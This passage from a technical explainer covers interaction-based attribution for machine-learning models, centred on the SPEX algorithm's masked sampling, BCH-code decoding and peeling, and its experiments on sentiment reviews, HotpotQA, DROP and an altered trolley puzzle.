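The first four methods score features one at a time, so with four objects they can't match each word to its own photograph, however accurate their scores are. The test therefore supports using pairs, but it gives no clear reason to prefer a larger p, because p = 0.7 did slightly better than 0.5 on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

The best method in the pointing game with several objects was exCLIP, which *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, 2025) derives for any differentiable model with two encoders. It scores only pairs of one word and one patch, which are the pairs the game measures. It did poorly in the test with chosen masks, and Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it omits single features and pairs within the picture or the caption. Moeller also found that CLIP's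 ability to match words to regions varies heavily between kinds of objects, so a low score in the pointing game may be due to the model confusing the objects rather than to a wrong explanation. Similarly, Baniecki and colleagues report scores of 0.89 for SigLIP-2 and 0.85 for CLIP with four objects, but the difference could reflect better recognition as easily as a better explanation.

Even p = 0.7 only partly answers the original objection. With 49 patches and 12 caption tokens, a typical mask still hides about 15 patches and 4 tokens. A much larger p would stay closer to the real input, but few masks would then drop both features in a given pair (only 1% at p = 0.9). If the fit leaves the same squared error, estimating a pair's score to a given accuracy takes about 7.7 times as many independent calls at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5.

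### What takes the place of a masked feature

Changing p changes how many features a mask removes, but not what the model receives in their place. Baniecki and colleagues set masked image patches to zero after normalising the colours, which makes each one a flat colour. In the caption, they use the encoder's attention mask to stop the other tokens from attending to the masked ones. They mention deleting the words or replacing them with a placeholder as alternatives.

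These choices measure different effects. Deleting "fails to" from "never fails to impress" leaves "never impress", and a low score from the model may be appropriate for that new phrase. A placeholder marks the gap, but the model then has to process a token that may be rare in ordinary text. Blurring a patch preserves its colour and rough shape, so a patch of clear sky would hardly change and would get an attribution near zero. Replacing the same patch with flat grey could change the output a lot.

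The replacement can even create interactions. Suppose that in the invented review each placeholder lowers the output by 0.5, whichever word it replaces. Every single-word score then rises by 0.5, and the pair scores stay the same. Now suppose instead that the first placeholder lowers the output by 1 and further placeholders have no effect. This adds x_1x_2x_3 − 1 to v. At order two with equal weights, every pair's score rises by 0.5 and every single word's score falls by 0.25, although the classifier treats the words themselves as before. R² is still 0.96, because the placeholder's effect is now part of v. Raising p makes this worse. At p = 0.9 the pair scores rise by 0.9, since a single placeholder causes the whole drop.

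Baniecki and colleagues found that the similarity of a fully masked picture and caption stays about the same for captions of different lengths. This makes it less likely that caption length distorts the scores, but it doesn't show that another replacement for the masked parts would give similar scores. One could test this directly by explaining the same input with two replacements and comparing the results.

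The gaps can instead be filled with realistic content, as Kang and colleagues did when they took missing medical measurements from other patients. This helps avoid strange inputs, but the scores then also depend on the source of that content. Values taken from other patients at random can still form implausible combinations, such as a large tumour with the measurements of a small one. The scores correctly describe whatever v the user defines, but someone who wants to know how the model would rate the picture without the dog has to choose a replacement that removes the dog and adds as little else as possible.

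## SPEX: designing masks so that the important interactions can be decoded

Regression needs a column for every group of features that might matter, so for long inputs most of the computation is for groups with no effect. SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which Kang and colleagues presented in 2025, finds the important groups without listing the others. It designs the masks so that it can identify the groups with large Fourier coefficients from the model's outputs. It adds coefficients together in batches, identifies the largest one in each batch from a pattern of signs, subtracts it and repeats.

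### Adding coefficients together

SPEX builds its masks from a matrix M of zeros and ones, with one column for each of the n features and a small number of rows, b. Each row is a mask. Adding rows together bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 2^b masks in all, and we call the model only on these. In symbols, the masks are Mᵀℓ, where ℓ runs over all strings of b bits.

Now write a group k as a string of n bits, with a 1 for each member. The product Mk, again with 1 + 1 = 0, is a string of b bits. Each bit records whether k contains an odd number of the features in one row of M. If two groups have the same Mk, their parity functions agree on all 2^b masks, so the outputs can only reveal the sum of their coefficients. A small Fourier transform of the outputs gives these sums:

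U(j) = 2^(−b) Σ_ℓ (−1)^⟨j,ℓ⟩ v(Mᵀℓ) = Σ_{k: Mk=j} F(k).

Here ⟨j,ℓ⟩ is the number of positions where both strings have a 1. Each string j labels a bin, and U(j) is the sum of the coefficients in that bin. Engineers call this mixing "aliasing".

In the invented review "Never fails. Superb.", v was −x_1 − 2x_2 + x_3 + 4x_1x_2 + 2x_1x_2x_3. Let M be the single row (1 1 0). One mask keeps no words and gives the output 0, and the other keeps "never fails" and gives 1. The bins are U(0) = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and U(1) = (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. The first bin contains the groups with an even number of the words "never" and "fails", whose coefficients 0.25, −0.75, 1.25 and −0.25 add up to 0.5. The second contains the other four groups, whose coefficients −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 add up to −0.5.

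Mixing is harmless if each bin has at most one large coefficient. A bin with one dominant coefficient is called a singleton, and SPEX tries to produce many of them. It fills M by coin tosses, as Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues did in *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (2019). They prove that any two different groups then share a bin with probability 1/2^b. Suppose v has 100 large coefficients and b is 8, which gives 256 bins. The probability that a given large coefficient shares its bin with another is at most 99/256, or 39%. SPEX uses three independent matrices, and the probability that the coefficient shares its bin with another large one in all three is at most 6%.

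Random entries also mean that nearly every mask keeps about half the features. SPEX therefore has the same drawback on long inputs as regression with equal weights.

### Reading a group from its signs

A singleton's total gives the approximate size of its coefficient but doesn't identify the group that the coefficient belongs to. SPEX finds the group by shifting the masks. Flipping feature i in every mask, from kept to masked or from masked to kept, reverses the parity of each group that contains i. The contribution of F(k) to its bin's total therefore changes sign if i is in k and stays the same otherwise.

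In the review, this needs three shifts:

| Feature flipped | The two masks | Outputs | U(0) | U(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing; never, fails | 0; 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| never | never; fails | −1; −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| fails | fails; never | −2; −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| superb | superb; all three | 1; 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The second bin changes sign only when we flip "never", so its dominant group is "never" alone. The first bin changes sign when we flip either "never" or "fails", so its dominant group is the pair. These groups do have the largest coefficients in their bins. We can estimate each coefficient by undoing the expected sign changes and averaging the four values. This gives −0.75 for "never", which is exact, and 1.5 for the pair, whose true coefficient is 1.25.

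The sizes vary from row to row because neither bin is a pure singleton. If there were six features and a bin contained only F({2, 5}) = 0.8, the six shifted values would be 0.8, −0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.8. The minus signs in positions 2 and 5 would identify the group as {2, 5}.

With 1,000 features, this takes 1,000 shifts for each matrix. At 256 masks per shift and three matrices, the total is about 770,000 model calls, far too many for most uses.

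### Fewer shifts with an error-correcting code

We can save calls by flipping several features at once. The sign of F(k) then reverses if k contains an odd number of the flipped features. Suppose there are 11 features, and we give each a different one of the 11 four-bit patterns with at least two ones, such as 0011, 0101 or 1110. In shift i, we flip every feature whose pattern has a 1 in position i. If the dominant group is the single feature with pattern 0101, the sign reverses only in shifts 2 and 4, so we can identify the feature with four shifts instead of 11.

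These short patterns fail for pairs because the features 0011 and 0101 together produce the signs of 0110, which is the pattern of a third feature. To identify larger groups, we need longer patterns whose combinations all differ. Communications engineers solved an equivalent problem when they designed error-correcting codes, which add check bits to a message so that a receiver can repair it after some bits have flipped. SPEX uses a family of these codes called BCH codes. The four-bit patterns above come from the simplest case, a Hamming code.

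A BCH code extends a message of n bits with p parity bits. Each parity bit is 1 if the message has an odd number of ones in a chosen set of positions, and 0 otherwise. The rows of a p-row matrix P list these sets, so the parity bits of a message k are Pk. The string (k, Pk) is a codeword. If the code corrects t errors, any two codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 positions, so a string that differs from one codeword in at most t positions differs from every other codeword in more than t.

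In SPEX, the message is the unknown group. Each row of P serves as a shift that flips the features in the row. A reversed sign means that the corresponding parity bit is 1, so the p shifts together give Pk, perhaps with some errors. The first n bits of the codeword are missing because SPEX never measures the group's members directly. It fills those positions with zeros, which is correct for every feature outside the group and wrong for each of its members. The string therefore differs from the true codeword in |k| positions, plus one for every wrong sign. The decoder recovers the group if

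(number of wrong signs) + |k| ≤ t.

This works only because important groups are small, since each feature in a group counts as one error. The number of shifts is roughly t·log₂ n. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard method, decodes the string without trying every possible group.

Kang and colleagues set t = 5, which takes 55 shifts for inputs of 974 to 1,992 features, instead of one per feature. Each member of a group counts as one of the five allowed errors, so for the group {2, 5}, up to three signs may be wrong. For a group of five, all 55 signs have to be right. Setting t to 6 would allow one more error but add 11 shifts, or 8,448 model calls.

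### When the signs are uncertain

The other coefficients in a bin act as noise. If the dominant coefficient's absolute value is larger than the sum of the others' absolute values, every sign is correct. This condition is stricter than necessary, because small coefficients mostly cancel. If the squares of the small coefficients add up to r over all groups, each bin's share is about r/2^b, so the noise in a bin has a typical size of √(r/2^b). With r = 0.1 and b = 8, this is 0.02.

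We can roughly estimate which coefficients SPEX can find by treating the noise as normally distributed. If a coefficient is twice as large as the noise, each sign has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, so about 1.3 of the 55 signs are wrong on average. The decoder can usually still identify a single feature or a pair with that many errors. If the coefficient is only as large as the noise, about nine signs are wrong, and decoding nearly always fails. Raising b by 2 halves the noise but quadruples the number of model calls.

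The basic method, hard decoding, compares each shifted value with the unshifted one and keeps only whether their signs agree. This loses information, because a shifted value close to zero is weak evidence for either sign. SPEX's soft decoding also uses the sizes, dividing each shifted value by the unshifted one and treating ratios near zero as unreliable. It decodes the most plausible sign pattern first. If that fails, it reverses the least reliable signs to try the next most plausible patterns in turn, up to a fixed limit. It can therefore succeed with more than t errors. Soft decoding is the default in the open-source package shapiq, which sets t to 5.

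Decoding can also return a spurious group. For a code with 55 parity bits and t = 5, about one in 120 random sign patterns is close enough to a codeword to be decoded. SPEX therefore checks that the decoded group belongs in the bin it came from (Mk = j). With 256 bins, a random group passes this check once in 256 times, so under hard decoding a bin of pure noise produces a group that passes about once in 31,000 attempts. SPEX also requires the correlation between the measured values and the group's expected signs to exceed a threshold, which Kang and colleagues set at 0.9.

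### The whole loop

The full procedure is as follows.

1. Draw three random matrices M_1, M_2 and M_3 with b rows each. Take the p rows of P as shifts, and add the zero shift, which flips nothing.
2. Call the model on every mask M_cᵀℓ + p_i, where c is the matrix, ℓ is a string of b bits and p_i is a shift.
3. For each matrix and shift, take the Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs. Every bin now has p + 1 values, one for each shift.
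4. Decode each bin, and apply the two checks to the result.
5. Estimate F(k) for each accepted group by undoing its expected sign changes and averaging the bin's values.
6. If several bins return the same group, average their estimates. Subtract the result, with the right sign for each shift, from the bin that contains the group under each of the three matrices.
7. Decode the changed bins again, and stop when no bin returns a new result.

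In step 6, Kang and colleagues' pseudocode sums the estimates, but their text describes an average. They must intend the average, because a sum would count a coefficient two or three times.

The subtraction in step 6 lets SPEX recover coefficients that never had a bin to themselves. Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *SPRIGHT*, the algorithm on which SPEX builds, illustrate this with four features and four nonzero coefficients: F({2}) = 2, F({2, 3}) = 4, F({1, 3}) = 1 and F({1, 2, 3, 4}) = 1. Their first matrix sorts groups by whether they contain features 3 and 4, and their second by whether they contain features 1 and 2:

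| Bin | First matrix (features 3, 4) | Second matrix (features 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | {2}: total 2 | empty: total 0 |
| 01 | empty: total 0 | {2} and {2, 3}: total 6 |
| 10 | {2, 3} and {1, 3}: total 5 | {1, 3}: total 1 |
| 11 | {1, 2, 3, 4}: total 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4}: total 1 |

The pair {2, 3} has the largest coefficient but shares its bin under both matrices. In the bin with total 5, flipping the four features one at a time gives 3, −3, −5 and 5. If the bin held only one coefficient, every result would be 5 or −5, so it must hold more than one. The other pair in this bin, {1, 3}, is alone in its bin under the second matrix, so its coefficient of 1 can be decoded there. Subtracting that 1 from 5 leaves only the coefficient of {2, 3}, which is 4, and a second round of decoding recovers it.

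Coding theorists call this process peeling. Li and colleagues calculate how many bins it needs when the groups are random and singletons can be recognised without error. With three matrices, 0.41 bins per nonzero coefficient in each matrix are enough, or 1.2 in total, provided the coefficients are few relative to 2^n. 256 bins per matrix could therefore handle about 630 coefficients, though the practical limit is probably lower because real models also have many small coefficients. Kang and colleagues cite this line of work as their reason for using three matrices.

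### Model calls and running time

The number of calls is C·2^b·(p + 1), where C is the number of matrices. Since p is about t·log₂ n, this is roughly C·2^b·t·log₂ n. With C = 3 and t = 5, the exact counts are:

| Features | Shifts, including the zero shift | Calls, b = 4 | Calls, b = 6 | Calls, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 21 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 28 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
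| 37–92 | 36 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 41 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 46 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 51 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 56 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

The number of calls rises in steps because BCH codes come in fixed lengths, and SPEX drops the positions it doesn't need. Going from 92 features to 1,992 raises the number of calls by only 56%. For short inputs, SPEX wastes calls. With 14 features there are only 16,384 masks, so trying them all would take fewer calls than SPEX does at b = 8, and would give every coefficient exactly.

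SPEX chooses all its masks before the first call, so the calls can run in parallel. With a large language model, the calls are still the largest part of the computation, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX may need too many when each call is slow or expensive. Butler and colleagues later reduced the number of calls with ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs.

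The remaining work of building the masks, transforming the outputs and decoding the bins takes only on the order of s·d·n steps, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the number of large coefficients and d is the size of the largest important group. By comparison, a regression for 1,000 features and groups of up to five would need more than eight trillion columns.

### From recovered coefficients to scores

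SPEX returns a short list of groups with their estimated Fourier coefficients. Putting these into the earlier formula for E_S, with the coefficients of all other groups set to zero, gives the Faith-Banzhaf scores at any order ℓ. Each recovered group T contributes only to the scores of its own subsets, and a group of five has just 32, so the conversion takes almost no time.

In the peeling example, the order-one explanation has an intercept of 2, a score of −4 for feature 2 and scores of zero for the other features. The order-two explanation has an intercept of 7, scores of −2, −12 and −10 for features 1, 2 and 3, and scores of 16 for the pair {2, 3} and 4 for the pair {1, 3}. R² rises from 0.18 to 0.95. Order three gives the same scores as order two because none of the example's four coefficients belongs to a group of exactly three features. Order four reproduces v exactly.

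The user can therefore choose the order ℓ after the model calls, or compare several orders without making more calls. With regression, a higher order requires a new and larger fit. Other indices can be computed from the same list. For example, the Shapley value of feature i is −2 times the sum of F(S)/|S| over the groups S of odd size that contain i. In the example this is −4 for feature 2 and zero for the rest, so the values sum to the full output, 4, minus the empty output, 8.

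### Why the earlier version used products and failed

Kang and colleagues had already tried a similar design for Möbius coefficients in *Learning to Understand*. Their algorithm also sorts coefficients into bins, identifies singletons and peels them off. To identify a group S, it masks a set of features throughout instead of flipping them. The Möbius coefficient a(S) disappears if the masked set contains any member of S and otherwise stays the same, so each test shows whether S and the masked set overlap.

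The same kind of test goes back to 1943, when the economist Robert Dorfman noted that mixing soldiers' blood samples would make it cheaper to screen them for syphilis, because a negative result clears everyone in the pool. Kang and colleagues used the theory of group testing to identify interactions of up to t features with about t·log n tests, much like the BCH code.

Möbius coefficients are sensitive to noise because each bin adds and subtracts up to 2^b outputs without averaging them. The proof that the earlier algorithm tolerates noise doesn't cover this effect, because it assumes that every bin, rather than every output, has the same amount of noise.

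The problem arises even in models with no randomness. Suppose v includes a parity function of ten features with a coefficient of 0.01. It changes the output by at most 0.01 and accounts for 0.0001 of the variance, so an explanation can ignore it. But when v is written as a sum of products of features, the coefficient of the ten-feature product is 0.01 × 2^10, or about 10. An algorithm that looks for large Möbius coefficients would report this group as one of the most important. SPEX avoids the problem by searching among Fourier coefficients and converting only the ones it finds.

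### Earlier sparse Hadamard transforms

The Fourier transform over masks is also called the Hadamard or Walsh–Hadamard transform. Computer scientists had studied fast ways to compute sparse Hadamard transforms long before SPEX. Cheraghchi and Lyu (2026), in *A Nonadaptive Sparse Fourier Transform in Every Dimension*, trace the problem to a 1989 theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. The theorem gives an algorithm that finds every coefficient whose square exceeds a chosen share of the sum of all the squares, in time polynomial in n and the number of coefficients.

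*A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) first applied the combination of bins and peeling to this transform. Its algorithm, SparseFHT, assumes that all but K coefficients are exactly zero. For large K, the peeling step leaves at most a small fraction of them undecoded with probability at least 1 − K^(2/3)·exp(−K^(1/3)/2). This bound is close to 1 for K = 1,000,000 but only 0.33 for K = 1,000. For K = 100 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

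Li and colleagues extended the approach to noisy outputs with an algorithm called SPRIGHT. One version draws many random shifts and pairs each with n others that differ from it in a single feature. Each pair gives an estimate of whether that feature belongs to the group, and the algorithm takes the majority result. This takes about n² shifts. A second version uses an error-correcting code and needs only a constant times n. The guarantee for both versions assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the groups with nonzero coefficients are chosen uniformly from all 2^n groups.

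That last assumption fits explanations poorly. A random group out of 1,000 features has about 500 members, but the important interactions in a text usually involve only a few words. SPRIGHT also can't take advantage of small groups, because it uses at least n shifts to identify each one. Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm failed on every problem they considered.

Amrollahi and colleagues used random matrices so that they no longer had to assume the groups were random, and were the first to exploit small group sizes. Their algorithm assigns features to buckets at random, so that most members of a group are alone in their bucket. A binary search then finds each isolated member with about log₂ n parity measurements. For k nonzero coefficients on groups of up to d features, the algorithm needs on the order of k·d·log n calls. In their experiments, it learned sparse graphs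 with about 800 vertices in two seconds, while earlier methods handled only about 100 in similar time.

They also give a guarantee for arbitrary functions. With probability 9/10, the squared error of a robust version is at most 1 + δ times that of the best k coefficients on groups of up to d features, for a small δ. But the constants are large. In the exact algorithm, the proof uses at least 128·d buckets in the first round. For groups of up to five among 1,000 features, this adds up to about 22,000 shifts per matrix, more than the 1,000 single-feature shifts meant to be replaced. An implementation could use fewer buckets, but the proof would no longer apply. SPEX's main departure from this earlier work is the BCH code, which reduces the shifts per matrix to 55.

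### What is proved

SPEX has no comparable guarantee. Kang and colleagues prove the recovery condition for a single bin, but leave the theoretical analysis of the whole algorithm to future work. We can't use this condition to predict how many signs will be wrong for a given model, or whether an early mistake will spread when SPEX subtracts a wrong coefficient from three bins. SPEX can also fail if v isn't sparse. A user can detect this failure by measuring R² on new random masks, which takes extra model calls.

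A later paper, *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026), uses a known result to show that a suitable set of masks determines any exactly sparse function uniquely. The outputs for those masks therefore contain enough information to recover the coefficients, but the result doesn't provide a fast way to do so.

Cheraghchi and Lyu give an efficient algorithm that, like SPEX, fixes all its masks in advance. For any v, with probability at least 9/10, the squared error of its approximation is at most a constant times that of the best approximation with k coefficients. The number of calls is on the order of k·n·log k. Because the algorithm doesn't exploit small group sizes, n = 1,000 features and k = 100 coefficients would require hundreds of thousands of calls, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. For functions on masks, the robust algorithm of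 2019 already offered a similar guarantee. Cheraghchi and Lyu's advance is a single method that also covers other kinds of Fourier transform.

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind SPEX, returns to products of features and recovers s nonzero Möbius coefficients exactly with about s·d·log(n/d) calls. The algorithm first masks a set of features and subtracts the new output from the full output. This gives the sum of the coefficients of every group that contains a masked feature. It then keeps splitting these groups into smaller batches, discarding any batch whose coefficients sum to zero, until each remaining batch contains a single coefficient.

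This requires exact outputs and coefficients that never cancel within a batch. With a real model, almost no total would be exactly zero, so the search could discard almost nothing. Each choice of mask also depends on earlier outputs, which limits how many calls can run at once.

Erginbas and colleagues point out a drawback of working with parities. A product of d features has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients. If a model's output rises by 1 only when five particular words are all present, SPEX has to find 32 coefficients of size 1/32. Some may be too small to decode, and the scores for that group would then be wrong. The error would barely lower R², because a random mask keeps all five words only once in 32 times, so the whole effect adds just 0.03 to the variance of v.

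## SPEX tested on long reviews, multi-document questions and an altered trolley puzzle

The case for using SPEX on real models depends on experiments, because no theorem establishes how well it will do on them. Kang and colleagues ran it on three sets of texts.

Sentiment contains 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, from 8–15 words up to 1,024–2,047. The features are words, the model is a version of DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) tuned to classify reviews, and v is the logit of the favourable class. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and its features are the articles' sentences. DROP contains questions that require adding, counting or sorting information in a passage, and its features are words. Kang and colleagues took 100 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP and used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. For both,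 v is the log-probability of the answer the model gave to the full text, whether or not it was right.

For each input, Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 new random masks, compared the predicted outputs with the real ones, and averaged R² over the inputs in each group. They ran SPEX at its largest setting, b = 8, which takes 16,128 to 43,008 model calls per input. The table gives most of the results. The Faith-Banzhaf scores come from ridge regression at the highest order they could run.

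| Input | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf (order) | Banzhaf values | Shapley values | Coefficients SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 1.00 (4) | 0.84 | 0.62 | 370 |
| Sentiment, 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.98 (3) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 209 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 (2) | 0.68 | −0.25 | 150 |
| Sentiment, 64–127 | 0.87 | | 0.66 | −1.17 | 118 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | | 0.59 | −17.31 | 82 |
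| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.84 (4) | 0.38 | −1.09 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.72 (3) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.59 (2) | 0.45 | 0.13 | 79 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | | 0.53 | −0.31 | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 (2) | 0.29 | −0.07 | 77 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | | 0.44 | −5.29 | 57 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | | 0.48 | −0.23 | 36 |

SPEX had a higher R² than the Banzhaf values in every group, though by only 0.04 on DROP passages of 256–511 words. It also beat LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model with extra weight on masks close to the full input. LIME and the Banzhaf values had R² scores within 0.02 of each other in every group but one.

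SPEX has no clear lead over regression with interactions. Kang and colleagues write that SPEX "uniformly outperforms all baselines" on Sentiment, but third-order Faith-Banzhaf is slightly ahead on reviews of 16–31 words. They call SPEX only competitive on HotpotQA, where regression performs better in two of the three groups they ran it on.

Most of the advantage over single-feature scores may come from including pairs. On reviews of 32–63 words, SPEX gains 0.25 over the Banzhaf values, and an ordinary regression on pairs gains 0.22. Kang and colleagues ran no pair regression on inputs with more than 63 features, so it is unclear how much SPEX's search adds to pairs alone on longer inputs. For 127 features, the regression would need 8,129 columns and, with SPEX's 31,488 masks, about 2 gigabytes of memory, which is feasible on a server. A thousand words form about half a million pairs, which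 would make it much harder to replace the search with a pair regression.

The SPEX column also measures something slightly different from the Faith-Banzhaf index, because it gives the R² of all the recovered coefficients, which can include groups of five features. An order-two Faith-Banzhaf explanation would lose the variance that belongs to larger groups, which is substantial on the shortest HotpotQA inputs. There, regression at orders one to four reached an R² of 0.38, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84. These figures should be close to the best possible, because so many masks were used for so few sentences. About 37% of the variance in Llama's answers therefore belongs to groups of three or more sentences, compared with about 4% of the variance in DistilBERT's output for groups of three or more words in the shortest reviews.

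SPEX also needs a large number of model calls. Kang and colleagues report that it often beat linear fits with a sixteenth of the calls, but it did less well in a later test by Butler and colleagues, who include much of the same group. They gave each method between 2n·log₂ n and 8n·log₂ n calls, using DistilBERT for reviews and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models for questions. SPEX caught up with a LASSO fit on single features only near the top of that range. For a HotpotQA input with 128 sentences, the top is 7,168 calls, less than a quarter of what SPEX used in the original test.

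### Why the Shapley values score below zero

An explanation that predicts the average output for every mask has an R² of zero, so one with a negative R² predicts the outputs less accurately than that constant. Shapley values can have a negative R² because they have to satisfy efficiency.

Suppose v is 4 on the full review and 0 on the empty one, and that with about half the words missing it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Shapley values add up to 4. A random mask keeps half the words on average, so the average prediction is 2, which is 2 too high. The mean squared error is therefore at least 4, while the variance is 0.25, so R² is at most −15.

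Kang and colleagues call the poor result unsurprising for scores designed to be efficient. The same applies to Faith-Shap, which scored −19.14 at order two and 0.73 at order four on the shortest HotpotQA inputs.

### Are the models really sparse?

SPEX recovered an average of 36 to 370 coefficients per input. On reviews of 128 words or more, it recovered fewer coefficients than there were words. Kang and colleagues also report these counts as a share of all 2^n coefficients, which is about 10^−302 for the longest reviews. This share is not very informative, because any list short enough to store would be a tiny share of 2^n.

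The share of variance that the short list explains is a better test of sparsity, and by this measure the evidence for sparsity weakens as inputs get longer. On the longest reviews, 82 coefficients explain 71% of the variance. The other 29% must come from coefficients that SPEX missed or estimated badly, not from random noise, because the classifier always returns the same logit for the same masked text.

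We can roughly estimate how many coefficients SPEX missed. If the variance of v is 1, the missing coefficients add noise of typical size √(0.29/256) ≈ 0.034 to each of the 256 bins, and SPEX can rarely decode a coefficient smaller than that. If all the missing ones are below this size, there must be at least 0.29/0.034² ≈ 250 of them, three times as many as the 82 SPEX found. The function may still be sparse compared with 2^1024, but the list of groups is incomplete. The list for DROP is even less complete, since it explains about half the variance.

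Other work supports sparsity on short inputs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, wrote the outputs of open language models on multiple-choice questions as sums of AND and OR terms. The largest 3–5% of the terms reproduced the output closely on all masks. For a 13-word question, that is still 500 to 800 terms. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, put the usual number of such terms at 50 to 150 per input.

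A short list of important terms can still be unstable. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the prompt around the question, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important terms changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. So an explanation of one prompt may not hold for another that a reader would consider identical.

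Checking for low degree is easier than checking for sparsity, because it doesn't require finding any coefficients. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses noise stability, which measures how similar a function's outputs stay when we randomly disturb all its inputs a little. For a function on masks, noise stability equals Σ_T ρ^|T| F(T)², where ρ is the correlation between the original mask and the disturbed one. The factor ρ^|T| shrinks as groups get larger, so if the sum is close to its maximum, most of the variance must belong to small groups.

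### Removing the most influential features

R² is a poor measure of an explanation's accuracy on masks close to the full input, so Kang and colleagues also tested the explanations on such masks. They used each explanation to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, masked them, and measured |v(full) − v(S)| / |v(full)|.

SPEX did about as well as the second-order indices on reviews of 32–63 words. It outperformed every other method on HotpotQA and DROP inputs of that length, and outperformed the single-feature methods on inputs of 64–127 features.

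However, the effects are much smaller on HotpotQA and DROP than on the reviews. In a poster by Kang and colleagues that plots removals of three to seven features, the ratio is around 1 or higher on the reviews, which is enough to bring the logit to zero or reverse its sign. On the other two sets it is only about 0.003 to 0.014. This is odd because a model usually gives its own short answer a high probability, so the log-probability is close to zero and hiding the key sentences should change it by a large multiple. Without an explanation for the small values, SPEX's lead on these two sets is hard to interpret.

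In the later test by Butler and colleagues, with 8n·log₂ n calls, SPEX chose more influential features than LASSO only on the reviews.

### Sentences that people marked

In HotpotQA, the sentences a person needs to answer each question are labeled, and these examples have at most three each. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and averaged the share of each interaction's sentences that were labeled. SPEX's average was higher than those of the third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap indices by 8.8, 9.2 and 6.2 percentage points at 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 model calls.

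Its own rate was only around 30% at best. Choosing at random would give 12.5% if three of 24 sentences were marked. When two sentences are marked, even a perfect method could reach only 77%, because they form just three groups and the other seven interactions must include at least one unmarked sentence. A single marked sentence also counts as much as a pair, so a method can score well without finding which sentences the model combines.

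A more direct example of the combination is a question about which weekday a magazine comes out, given only that it nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. One marked sentence names the TV Choice Awards, another describes *TV Choice* as a weekly magazine, and the third gives Tuesday as the day it goes on sale. Of the 341,376 possible groups of three among the 128 sentences, SPEX ranked this one highest. Kang and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often SPEX succeeds.

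Better agreement with the labels doesn't necessarily show that an explanation is right about the model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that matching reference sentences doesn't confirm that they influenced the output, and that a model can also produce plausible text from memory. *ICE* (2026), which tests explanations by altering the input, found almost no correlation (absolute value below 0.04) between overlap with human labels and faithfulness. Llama may rely on a sentence that no annotator marked, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the labels.

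In the Rainsford example, masking the three sentences provides the evidence that the model used them. The annotators' labels are evidence that a person would have used them too. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, also point out that annotators marked sentences without grouping them, which makes the labels hard to compare with interactions. Their paper rates the evidence for SPEX, which Bin Yu also co-authored, as partial on three of five criteria. It rates the evidence as missing on the other two, including whether anyone has used the explanations to make a change that then worked.

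### The altered trolley puzzle

The nearest thing to such a change comes from an altered trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. In Kang and colleagues' version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model has to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The correct answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

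Here v was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", and the features were the words of the story. The Shapley values attributed the model's error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original problem, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to it.

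In a follow-up by Butler and colleagues, replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is much better evidence than the scores alone, because masking a word removes both its wording and its meaning. A synonym keeps most of the meaning, so the error must depend on the wording.

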